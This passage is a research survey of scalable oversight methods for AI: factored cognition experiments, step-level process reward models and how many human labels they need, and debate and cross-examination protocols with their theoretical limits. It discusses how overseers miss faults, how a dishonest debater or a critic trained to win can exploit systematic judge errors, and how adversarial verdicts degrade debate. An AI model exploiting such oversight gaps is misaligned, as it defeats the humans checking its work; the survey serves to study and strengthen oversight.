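The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition, the idea of breaking intellectual work into small pieces that are easier to check. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument without the rest of the review and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

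The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55 percent when judges saw only the claim, 65 percent when they also saw quotations, and 69 percent when the argument included subclaims. These figures overstate accuracy because Ought chose the pass mark and the method of combining judgements separately for each version after seeing the data. Other settings gave between 55 and 67 percent for the version with subclaims. The gain from 65 to 69 percent is also tiny, from 33 correct verdicts out of 51 to 34 out of 49, although the version with subclaims took 4.5 times as many judgements.

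Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no quotation could show that evidence for the political part was missing. Ought concluded that many of the steps were still too complex and suggested larger arguments with simpler steps, but had not yet tested this.

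In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used splitting to train a model at OpenAI. The model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries of single pieces without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each label based on reading a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. They didn't train a model on such labels, so it is unclear how many would have been needed to reach the same quality.

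Training on only the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combined them worked about as well as training on all the pieces. This suggests that one rule can work for pieces at every level. But whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the separate pieces, because the final summary contained errors from every level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about details too minor for any chapter summary that add up to a major theme.

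AISI still lists task decomposition among the oversight methods that need more evidence, both experimental and theoretical, on when they work.

### Step size in recent verifiers

Most developers of process reward models, the trained verifiers that score every step, cut solutions at line breaks or other fixed markers. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the field has no principled way to decide where a step begins and ends, and verifiers penalise sound reasoning when a cut falls in an awkward place. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) instead chooses the cuts based on the writing model's confidence in its next words. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews work on verification and finds no earlier study that derives an optimal step size.

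In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how often a verifier should check a solution while a model is writing it. The verifier scored several partial solutions at regular intervals, and the model continued only the best ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, checking every third step gave the highest accuracy on 500 competition-style problems, about 4 percentage points above checking every step. Checking every third step reached about 88 percent accuracy with a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5 percent. A smaller mathematics model did best with a check every two steps, and checking every four steps was too infrequent. A general-purpose model without mathematics training needed a check at every step. On harder problems from the AIME, a mathematics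 competition for school students, all the models tended to do better with less frequent checks.

One reason may be that many steps contain little to check. More than half of the verifier's scores changed by less than 1 percent of the scale over two steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting reasoning at line breaks makes the steps too small, and that scores for incomplete thoughts add noise. But their results are only indirect evidence of how small the steps should be when people label them, because they measured how often the model found the right answer, not how many faults the verifier caught, and because checking less often also freed computation for exploring more solutions.

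In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) compared whole-proof and step-level checking more directly on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Two versions of GPT-5.4 that judged whole proofs averaged 16 and 15.33 correct verdicts over three runs. Judging the proofs one sentence at a time raised the number of correct verdicts to 18.

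Sun's own method also got 18 right. It makes the model write out a fuller derivation of each step and separate what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is trivial. A step passes only if every outside result it uses has a proof or a precise citation and that result's conditions are met. This method caught every invalid proof, one more than checking single sentences did, but it also rejected one more valid proof. The three valid proofs it rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One, for example, divided by quantities that specialists take to be positive, although the stated conditions allowed them to be zero.

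A difference of two proofs out of 21 is weak evidence, and the proofs and discussions of them were public. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun asked it to find flaws or gaps in a whole proof. Sun suspects that this model had learned from material about the challenge, but the result still makes it harder to credit step-level checking with the improvement.

Steps can also be the wrong size for the checker's standard. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs written in ordinary language. Experts found that it had wrongly rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps, or about 4 percent. If false alarms at this rate were independent, 45 percent of correct 20-step solutions would pass, but only 9 percent of correct 60-step ones. Some of the students' steps were smaller than the items in the marking rubric, and these counted as wrong even when the mathematics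 was valid. The system's error messages, by contrast, were often too detailed, because Lean reported failures far below the level at which the student was thinking.

### Faults that no single step contains

Consider a solution to a different problem, which is to show that every square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 8:

1. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 and n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1.
2. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8 and n² leaves a remainder of 1.
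3. If n is a multiple of 4, then n² is a multiple of 16 and leaves a remainder of 0.
4. So the remainder is 0 or 1 in each case.

The first three steps are correct, and so is step 4 if "each case" means the two cases above it. But the solution leaves out even numbers that are not multiples of 4, such as 2, 6 and 10. The square of 2 is 4, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the claim is false. An overseer who sees only the two results and the closing sentence has no reason to object. One who also sees the problem can reject step 4, but only by checking whether the two cases cover every number, and none of the steps includes that check.

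Splitting saves the most time when overseers don't have to read everything before each step, but that is also when they are most likely to miss such faults. They can miss a lost assumption in the same way. A correct version of the proof about 24 shows that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for odd n. If a later step cites only "n³ − n is a multiple of 24" and applies it to n = 4, the result is 60, which is not a multiple of 24. The step still looks valid to anyone who sees only the shortened citation. *ProofFlow* (2025) gives an example of faulty structure in which a sketch of a proof by induction merges the starting case with the step from smaller numbers to larger ones. The sketch has the right idea but is not a proper induction as written.

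*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research mathematics, therefore checks the whole proof separately after checking its parts. Reviewers read the original problem and the finished proof as one argument. They look for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections, missing cases, and a conclusion that differs from what the problem asked. One concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers accepted it. This rule makes sense for faults that most reviewers miss, because a majority vote would discard the one review that found the fault.

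Very small steps can also lead overseers to reject too many solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguishes fatal errors from recoverable ones, which are local defects that don't necessarily invalidate the whole proof. Overseers will find recoverable errors more often when the steps are finer. A verifier that rejects a solution for any faulty step will then reject proofs that a mathematician would accept after a small correction. Recording whether each error is fatal avoids this, but the overseer has to know what the rest of the proof depends on.

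An overseer can combine small steps with one reading of the whole solution. In the example with 60 steps at 1 unit each, adding a 20-unit reading raises the figure from 106 to 142, if the reading is as reliable as the step labels. This is still well below the 210 for large steps, and small steps would keep their advantage with a reading of up to 58 units. The reading would catch a missing case like the one above, but it might not catch an obfuscated argument, in which people can't find the faulty step even though they know or suspect the argument is wrong.

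## How many labels trained verifiers have used

The first verifiers for written mathematics were trained on solutions labeled by whether their final answers matched an answer key, rather than by human judges. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that people had written and solved. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, which produced about 750,000 whole-solution labels from about 7,500 human answers.

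For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger would have. With few training problems, however, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues believe that it learned the right answers to those problems before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. All 100 solutions to a problem share one right answer, so they are far from independent.

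### From answer keys to 800,000 step labels

An answer key also accepts bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one verifier on automatic labels for 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000 labels. For a second verifier, people compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because this sample was small, they started the second verifier from the weights of the first.

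The table gives the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The last column shows how often human raters found at least one wrong step in solutions with a right answer.

| What the solver learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
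| Human-written solutions | Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps gave similar answer accuracy but different rates of faulty reasoning. Most of the difference in faulty reasoning came from how the solver was trained. For the same solver, replacing the outcome-trained verifier with the step-trained one lowered the rate only from 4.4 to 3.5 percent. The raters disagreed too often for this drop to be good evidence of an improvement. The 4.4 percent would have been 0.6 percent if both raters had to see an error, and 8.3 percent if only one did.

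The outcome-trained verifier did well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

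About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from the competition-style MATH collection, and far more human labels. Labellers gave 1,085,590 verdicts on the steps of 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and unfinished work left the PRM800K dataset, which has about 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first bad step. To join that main phase, they had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75 percent of 30 test items.

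The resulting verifier, a fine-tuned GPT-4, picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems, from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It scored 72.9 percent on 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams. On the same questions, majority voting scored 61.3 percent and an outcome-trained verifier scored 63.8 percent, although the latter was trained on about ten times as many solutions.

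The two training sets also contained different solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using labels from the large verifier instead of people. Step labels were better at every size they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so the label "reject" adds little information, but the position of the error is still informative. This agrees with the earlier calculation that step labels help more when many solutions are faulty. The results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of label, since a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

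The same experiment also tested the effect of label noise. Verifiers trained on whole-solution labels from the large verifier were noticeably better than verifiers trained on the same number of answer-key labels for the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer key mislabels as correct. The result is evidence that label noise matters in practice, but the experiment didn't vary the error rate of human labellers, and it judged the verifiers only by final answers.

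### Choosing which solutions to label

To build PRM800K, researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier, rather than random samples. The verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions. Because of this selection, only 14 percent of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer.

Lightman and colleagues estimated the gain from this choice, called active learning, again using small verifiers and labels from the large one. Four fifths of each training set consisted of the most convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the rest were the most convincing solutions that remained. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimated that these labels were 2.6 times as efficient as labels on random solutions. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in made the results unstable and brought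 no further gain. The method also relies on an answer key, which proofs don't have.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, choose which solutions to label without using an answer key. Their verifier, ActPRM, has several output heads that score each step separately. They obtain a label for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted fault, the average confidence is below 95 percent or the standard deviation of the heads' scores is above 0.5 percentage points.

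ActPRM was tested on ProcessBench, the collection of expert first-error labels described earlier. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. With half of the labels from a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3, the same as with all of them. Training on a random half gave a score 3.3 points lower. ActPRM then selected about 60 percent of more than a million further solutions and reached an F1 of 75.0.

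All of these labels came from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model. Selection might not reduce the number of human labels needed by as much, because the solutions that confuse a verifier are probably harder for people too. Suppose selection makes labels 2.6 times as efficient but raises the overseers' noise rate from 5 to 20 percent. In the running example, the higher noise rate raises the number of solutions needed from 24,700 to 69,600. Dividing by 2.6 gives 26,800, slightly more than without selection.

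The possible gain also depends on the verifier class. With the class of cutoffs, an overseer can take the 1,480 steps in 74 random solutions, sort them by score, judge the middle one, then judge the middle of the half still uncertain, and so on. Eleven judgements locate the cutoff and settle all 1,480 verdicts, if the overseer applies the same cutoff to steps after a fault. With the class that has 1,000 unrelated doubtful steps, a verdict on one step doesn't help judge any other, so selection only avoids repeats and undisputed solutions. The average error rate then falls to 5 percent after about 630 labels instead of 3,700. The measured gains of 2- to 2.6-fold are smaller than both of these, though they come from real networks, whose mistakes can't be located in advance.

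### Step labels from sampled completions

A developer with an answer key can also produce step labels automatically. The developer cuts a solution off after some step, has a model complete it many times, and records the share of completions that reach the right answer. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), Math-Shepherd and MiPS, two early systems of this kind, use that share to estimate whether the step is correct.

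The proof about 24 shows why the two can differ. We can turn it into a question with a short answer: what is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every odd n? The answer is 24, because 24 always divides n³ − n and n = 3 gives exactly 24. Suppose a model completes the solution ten times from step 3 and ten times from step 4.

| Last step given | Is it valid? | Completions that answer 24 | Label if more than half must succeed |
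|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: the product is a multiple of 4 and of 6 | Yes | 3 of 10 | faulty |
| Step 4: any multiple of 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24 | No | 10 of 10 | valid |

After step 3, seven completions take the least common multiple of 4 and 6 and answer 12. After step 4, the false rule leads directly to 24. Both labels are wrong, and a more generous labeling rule that requires only one success corrects only the first.

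Some of the error in these labels is random. With ten completions, the measured share that reach the right answer has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. More completions reduce that error, but they only give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step. This likelihood doesn't always match whether the step is valid, and the mismatch is a systematic error that neither more completions nor more labelled solutions remove. The label can also change with the model, because a better model would recover from the same step 3 more often.

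*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers use "process reward model" for verifiers that estimate a partial solution's chance of success, and others use it for verifiers that judge individual steps. The chance of success may be more useful for deciding which partial solution to continue, but an overseer who wants to know whether a proof holds needs the judgments of its steps.

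Duan and colleagues report that sampled labels are poor at locating the first error and depend heavily on the model that writes the completions. In response, the team behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a verifier from the Qwen family of models, also asked a language model to find the first error and filtered out sampled labels that looked unreliable. Duan and colleagues say this improved the verifier significantly. A later system, UniversalPRM, dropped sampling and took a majority vote over several prompts to a judging model. *FreePRM* (2025) lists both sampling and judging among the methods that may produce noisy labels and so make a verifier worse.

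Verifiers trained on machine labels have nevertheless scored higher. On ProcessBench, Duan and colleagues report 57.5 for a verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels, 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, 74.3 for UniversalPRM and 75.0 for their own. A good score on this test therefore doesn't require hundreds of thousands of human labels. The verifiers also differ in their training solutions, so we can't conclude from these scores that a machine label is better than a human one. Machine labels take computing time instead, and by the same estimate, the Qwen verifier's labels required generating more than 17 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

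*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a verifier for systems that look up documents before they answer, and it also takes its labels from QwQ-32B. To check these labels, the research team labelled the steps of 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the model 84 percent of the time. If the team's labels were all correct and the model's errors were random, η would be 0.16, and by the noise formula the verifier would need almost four times as many solutions as with correct labels.

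In a second audit, a frontier model checked the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, the labeller had to decide whether a passage added new useful information, which is a vaguer question than whether it was valid. Even so, labels can be good on average but poor on the steps that matter most here.

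A formal checker avoids this problem where one applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work on training step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation.

### A verifier from 8,000 human labels

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to select training data for a verifier called ThinkPRM. A reasoning model wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, giving a verdict on each step. The researchers kept a check only if its format was right, its length was reasonable, and every verdict matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered 8,099 step labels, and used these checks to fine-tune several existing reasoning models.

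The test used the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, whose problems come from OlympiadBench and OmniMath. The verifier only had to judge whether each solution was correct, whereas ActPRM had to locate the first error, so their F1 scores are not comparable. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Verifier | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.1 | 32.7 |
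| No training, asked for a verdict | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| No training, asked to find the first faulty step | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| Trained on the 1,000 checks | 87.3 | 85.7 |

Changing the question, which takes no labels, gave about a third of the improvement on the first set and half on the second. Another part came from teaching the model to finish. Before training, it gave no usable verdict on 13 to 19 percent of the solutions, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. After training, this fell to about 2 percent. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5 to about 76, but more than half of its outputs had been unusable before training. The training therefore did much to bring out an ability the models already had, and Donoway and colleagues expect a few labels to be enough in that case.

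Khalifa and colleagues also trained a conventional verifier, which scores each step without writing out any reasoning. They started from the same model as ThinkPRM and used all of PRM800K's training data, about 712,000 step labels by their count. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. Their learning curves vary the number of human labels from 4,000 to 8,000 for ThinkPRM, and from 1,000 to 98,000 labelled solutions for the conventional verifier. The model stays fixed within each curve, but the training method differs between the two, so the hundredfold reduction in labels comes mostly from letting the verifier reason before it answers.

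Using more human labels still improved the choice of solutions to MATH problems, though results in other subjects dropped somewhat. Filtering checks against all of PRM800K left 65,000 to train on. The kind of label mattered as well. When the researchers kept every check with the right overall verdict and ignored the verdicts on earlier steps, they had 128,000 checks but got a substantially worse verifier.

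The figure of 8,000 excludes the human labels on solutions for which no check matched, although the filter needed those labels too. The filter is also more likely to keep solutions that the reasoning model can already judge correctly, so labels on the solutions hardest for the model to judge are the least likely to be used.

Some methods need many labels. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, in *Beyond Strict Verification*, combined 33 existing verifiers and used whole-solution labels to learn how much weight to give each. With all the labels, the best weighting was up to 11.2 points more accurate than a simple average. With 1 percent of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1 percent on average, even though the method had only a few dozen weights to learn. They then inferred most of the weights from how often the verifiers agreed with one another, which works if the verifiers err independently.

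### Expert grades for whole proofs

The verifiers discussed so far worked on problems with short answers. To train a verifier for proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and had mathematical experts grade a random sample of model-written proofs. The experts gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The verifier analyzed each proof in writing and then graded it, and its training reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's.

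As with any whole-solution label, the verifier could earn full reward for giving the proof about 24 a low grade even if the fault it reported in step 2 did not exist. The experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from these grades to check whether a reported fault exists and justifies the grade. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate.

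As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues then began to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and several further checks test each reported fault. If the checks confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If they confirm no faults, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

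Experts confirmed that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its fully solved problems had passed 64 separate analyses. If each analysis has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a certain kind of fault, all 64 will miss it less than once in a million cases. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, all 64 will miss it every time, and the next verifier, trained on the automatic labels, will learn to accept it too. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but that agreement is less reassuring for faults that experts also tend to miss.

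### Why the counts differ from the formula

The elimination formula requires 13,900 solutions at b = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05. The last column uses the formula in reverse to show how long a description the labels in each experiment would cover at the same ε and δ. These lengths are calculated as if every label were correct, every solution were an independent draw, and the verifier agreed with all the labels.

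| Verifier | Solutions with human labels | Step labels | Description length covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 1,560 | 9,856 | 108 bits |
| Lightman and colleagues | 75,000 | about 800,000 | 5,400 bits |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1,000 | about 8,000 | 68 bits |

Sixty-eight bits are about eight characters of text, too few to describe a mathematical verifier from scratch. Even Lamb and colleagues' shortest standard LoRA adaptor took 800,000 bits. So the formula gives no guarantee for any of these verifiers, although they work fairly well.

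Pretraining accounts for much of this. The model behind ThinkPRM scored 72.8 before training on any of the 8,099 labels. Those labels also carry little information, because 92 percent of them are "valid" and a simple code can store them in about 0.39 bits each, or roughly 3,200 bits in total. The rest of the verifier's ability must come from pretraining and from the million or so tokens of machine-written checks. The formula also covers the worst-case class and distribution, while the experiments involve one actual class and distribution.

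Because labels are correlated, large datasets contain less independent information than their label counts suggest. The 800,000 labels in PRM800K come from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Counting each solution as an independent draw, the dataset would cover 5,400 bits. If all solutions to a problem depended on the same difficult step, it would be worth only about 12,000 independent draws and would cover 860 bits. The actual figure is between these two. Lightman and colleagues left open how many distinct problems a verifier needs.

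The tests are also easier than the task the formula describes. The 500 MATH problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and ProcessBench leaves out solutions the experts could not agree on.

Finally, the error rates in the experiments are much higher. An F1 of 75 on ProcessBench means an error rate of 25 percent if the verifier is equally accurate on correct and faulty solutions. At ε = 0.25, the formula requires 2,800 solutions instead of 13,900.

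A verifier's error rate doesn't determine how often it can pick a correct solution out of many. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts half of the correct ones and 1 percent of the faulty ones. It misjudges 10.8 percent of the solutions, but a random pick from those it accepts is correct about 93 percent of the time. On a hard problem where only 2 of 100 solutions are correct, a verifier that misjudges 5 percent of the correct solutions and 5 percent of the faulty ones accepts about 2 correct and 5 faulty solutions, so a random pick is correct only 28 percent of the time. The 78.2 percent that Lightman and colleagues report therefore can't be converted into a value of ε.

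Requiring that a verifier never accept a faulty solution is a stricter target than ε and can take far more labels. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of verifiers in H instead of its logarithm. In the running example, H can hold 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers.

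## Asking a human to judge only the disputed step

An overseer who labels every step of a 20-step solution spends most of that time confirming steps that nobody doubts. In cross-examination, one model, the writer, writes out every step, and a second model, the critic, flags one step as faulty. The overseer judges only that step. Cross-examination is a form of debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018.

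### One judgement instead of twenty

Suppose step 14 of a 20-step solution is the false rule from the proof about 24, and every other step follows from the ones before it.

1. The writer produces all 20 steps.
2. The critic checks them and names step 14, perhaps adding the counterexample 12.
3. The overseer reads step 14 and any earlier results it uses, but not the rest of the solution.
4. The overseer finds the step faulty, so the solution fails. It would have passed if the overseer had found the step valid or the critic had named no step.

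If the critic named step 15, which follows correctly from step 14, the overseer would have to call it valid, and the faulty solution would pass. The critic therefore has to find a step that fails even if all the earlier ones hold. Such a step exists exactly when the solution is faulty. If the critic finds every fault and the overseer never errs, one judgement is enough to reach the right verdict.

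Judging only one step per solution also leaves less room for human error. If the overseer misjudges 5 percent of steps, 95 percent of correct solutions pass, compared with 36 percent when the overseer judges all 20 steps. If a developer uses these verdicts as training labels, the noise formula gives 24,700 solutions at η = 0.05, and labelling them takes 24,700 judgements instead of 494,000. Even if the critic missed a random fifth of the faults, 42,500 solutions would be enough.

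These savings depend on the overseers' mistakes being random. If overseers always reject one valid kind of inference, a critic trained to win will learn to dispute steps that use it. Every correct solution that contains such a step then fails, as it did when overseers judged every step.

### Why log s + 3 bits are enough

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect, across the question and the debate, to decide correctly whatever the dishonest side writes. The paper's main tool is the circuit, a network of logic gates that each compute one output bit from two input bits. If a circuit with s gates can answer a yes-or-no question, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

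The proof is a cross-examination of the circuit, whose layout everyone knows:

1. The writer claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic names one gate. With s gates to choose from, the name takes log₂ s bits.
3. The judge reads the name and then three more bits, which are the output that the writer gave for this gate and its two inputs.
4. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, the judge decides on 1. The judge also decides on 1 if the critic named the final gate and the writer gave its output as 1, which contradicts the writer's claim. Otherwise the answer is 0.

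If the true answer is 0, an honest writer gives the true output of every gate, and the critic has no error to find. If the true answer is 1, correct outputs at every gate would lead to a final output of 1. A writer who gives 0 for the final gate must therefore have given at least one gate an output that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the critic names that gate.

For a circuit with a million gates, this comes to 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds one bit. It is hard to do much better, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible sequences of reads. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits.

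Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge who inspects a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in n and no time limit, given a polynomial-length hint that depends only on n. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown that a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class without the hint, before a judge who works in polynomial time. In the new proof, the writer must write out that judge's calculation, and the critic names one gate in it. In the other direction, a judge who inspects so few bits has only polynomially many places it could ever read, so deleting the rounds it could never read leaves a debate of polynomial length.

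Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of one million bits takes around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. That matches the lower bound, but the upper bound depends on the number of gates in the circuit. If that number is the square of the question's length, or a trillion, the upper bound is 43 bits.

These numbers count the bits a judge inspects in a single decision, not training labels. The judge never errs, and both debaters know the judge's rule. In the running example, the critic's choice among 20 steps also takes only 5 bits, but the overseer then has to understand a sentence of mathematics, which is much harder than comparing three bits. In the total m + n + qN, these results concern only q.

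### What debate costs in training

The 2018 proposal assumed that an honest debater could do unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for problems whose solution a person could check by reading a long but complete written argument. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs to do on the order of T log T work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a human a fixed number of times, regardless of T.

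The theorems model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. When a debater needs to know what a person would say about a step, it predicts the answer from its pretraining and earlier debates. Only the judge asks actual people, so the number of human answers needed for training equals the number of questions the judge asks. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust the writer's answer unless the critic objects. The theorems limit the number of questions in each debate, but not the number of debates needed to train good debaters.

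People do not always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also treats each judgement as random. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because of a methodological flaw. The model has to state how likely a human rater is to agree about the flaw, say 75 percent. If the critic disputes that estimate, the judge asks many raters, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

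The number of raters is fixed but can be huge. It depends on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when the probabilities of single judgements change slightly. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, but the number also grows with K². In a proof with 20 necessary steps that raters almost always accept, lowering each acceptance probability by one percentage point lowers the chance that all 20 pass by about 18 points, so K is close to 20. The protocol saves human work only when K is well below the square root of T, which is about 4.5 for this proof.

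Random disagreement among raters is also the easier kind of error to handle. In this model, whatever most people say about a step is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions.

### When debaters have to learn the judge's rule

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who know at the start which rules the judge might follow, but not which one the judge uses. In each round the debaters get a question, propose yes or no, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer. A mistake is a round in which they propose the wrong answer. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without using randomness when every verdict follows the rule.

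Now suppose up to k verdicts break the rule. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus lower-order terms. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters make on the order of d × k mistakes.

Suppose d = 5, and the debaters face the same question repeatedly, with 20 possible arguments. Either none of the arguments convinces the judge and the correct answer is no, or exactly one does and the correct answer is yes. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can try all 20 in ten rounds. If they alternate between proposing yes and no during those rounds, they make five mistakes and know the answer by the end.

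If an adversary can change up to ten "yes" verdicts to "no", the debaters can no longer rule out an argument after one failure, because the adversary may have hidden its success. They have to try each argument 11 times, which makes 220 tries in 110 rounds and raises the number of human judgements from 10 to 110. If they alternate again, they make 55 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can get the average number of mistakes much below d × k, which is 50 here. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average for any set of possible rules.

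A misjudged debate does more harm than a wrong label because most verdicts contain so little information. An ordinary label is direct evidence about the answer, so correct labels soon outnumber a few wrong ones. In the example, a "no" means only that two particular arguments failed. Only one argument in 20 can get a "yes", and if the judge wrongly rejects it, the debaters lose the only verdict that would have settled the question. To make up for each possible error, they have to go through all the arguments again.

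The adversary in this example sees the arguments before deciding which verdicts to change. Random errors would do much less damage. If the judge missed the convincing argument in a random 10 percent of rounds, trying each argument three times would leave only a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing it every time, and 30 rounds would be enough.

Random errors can still be worse for debaters than for ordinary learners. In another example by Lechner and colleagues, every question has the same correct answer, and on each question three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average. Now suppose that in a random third of rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the arguments. The judge is then right in three quarters of the remaining two thirds, which is half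 of all rounds. The verdicts therefore contain no information about the answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time however long they continue. An ordinary learner with a third of its labels wrong would soon find the answer by taking the majority.

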